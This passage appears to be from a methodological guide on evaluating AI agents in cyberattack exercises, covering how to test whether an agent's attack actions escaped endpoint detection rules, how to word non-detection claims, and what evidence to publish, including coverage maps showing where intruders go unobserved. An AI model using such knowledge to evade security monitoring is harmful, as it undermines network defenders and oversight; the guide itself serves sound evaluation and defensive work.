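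The second set may not need a second attack. If the sensors only record and raise alerts, the evaluator can run the agent once with all logging turned on, then delete the records that a typical company wouldn't have collected and run that company's detection rules over the rest. This doesn't work for products that block actions or for an agent that checks which sensors are present, because either would change the attack.

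### Wording the claim

The wording should depend on how much of this work the evaluator has done. With the replay results above and successful controls before and after the run, an evaluator could write:

> The agent carried out 20 attack actions and raised no alerts. In three of them, its methods escaped working detection rules. The standard test for each of these three raised an alert in all 10 repeats, while the agent's version raised none in 10 replays. The other 17 actions are not evidence that the agent avoided working alerts. The evaluation did not test whether the agent escaped the rules deliberately.

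This is a strong claim because the evidence excludes the main alternatives for the three actions it concerns. Without the replays, the claim has to be more limited:

> The agent raised no alerts during 20 attack actions. Standard tests had raised alerts for six of these actions and none for nine, and the other five were untested. The lack of alerts for the six may mean that the agent's methods evaded the detection rules or that the sensors failed during the run.

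Without a coverage map, the evaluator can't make even the second version of the claim and can say only that the named sensors raised no alerts. AISI stays within this limit when describing its cloud exercise and doesn't credit the agent with stealth.

The following claim is unsupported, even with the full map and the replays:

> The agent completed 20 attack actions undetected, demonstrating that it can evade commercial EDR products.

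"Undetected" suggests that the sensors could have detected all 20 actions, and it obscures the possibility that many of them are in the logs. "Evade" implies intent. "Commercial EDR products" generalizes a result for three rules in one configuration to a whole industry.

Prinos and Brush recommend that researchers limit claims about a product's rules to the telemetry source they measured, and check those claims against an independent record from the attacker's side where possible. An evaluator who reports "no alert" should therefore say where they looked. For example, a search of Defender's Advanced Hunting tables doesn't cover everything in the Windows event logs.

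### What to publish

Readers can check a claim of non-detection only if they know what evidence it is based on. For example, AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Bitdefender 2026* (2026) reports alerts and telemetry separately for the steps of an attack, and explains that the product ran in detection-only mode, so blocking didn't cut the test short. Its overall coverage statement counts a step if the product produced either an alert or relevant telemetry, so readers need the separate results to see which steps produced alerts.

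An evaluator who reports that an AI agent raised no alerts should publish:

- the number of actions with each of the four results, how many different cells they matched, and how many actions the range blocked
- the sensors, their versions and settings, the detection rules, and whether blocking was on
- the date of each test, the number of repeats and how many raised an alert
- the results of the controls before and after the run, including benign actions that should not have raised alerts
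- the rules for dividing the log into actions and matching them to tests, and how often the two labellers agreed
- the agent's instructions, including anything about monitoring or stealth
- the replay results, with any changes to the recorded commands

Some products, such as Defender, respond automatically. For these, Prinos and Brush also advise reporting the automatic responses alongside the results of the rules the operator configured, so readers can tell which part of the product acted.

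A full coverage map can be sensitive if the range copies a live network, because the "no record" cells show where an intruder could work unobserved. In that case, the evaluator can publish the counts and give the map itself to an outside reviewer, at least until someone has closed the gaps.
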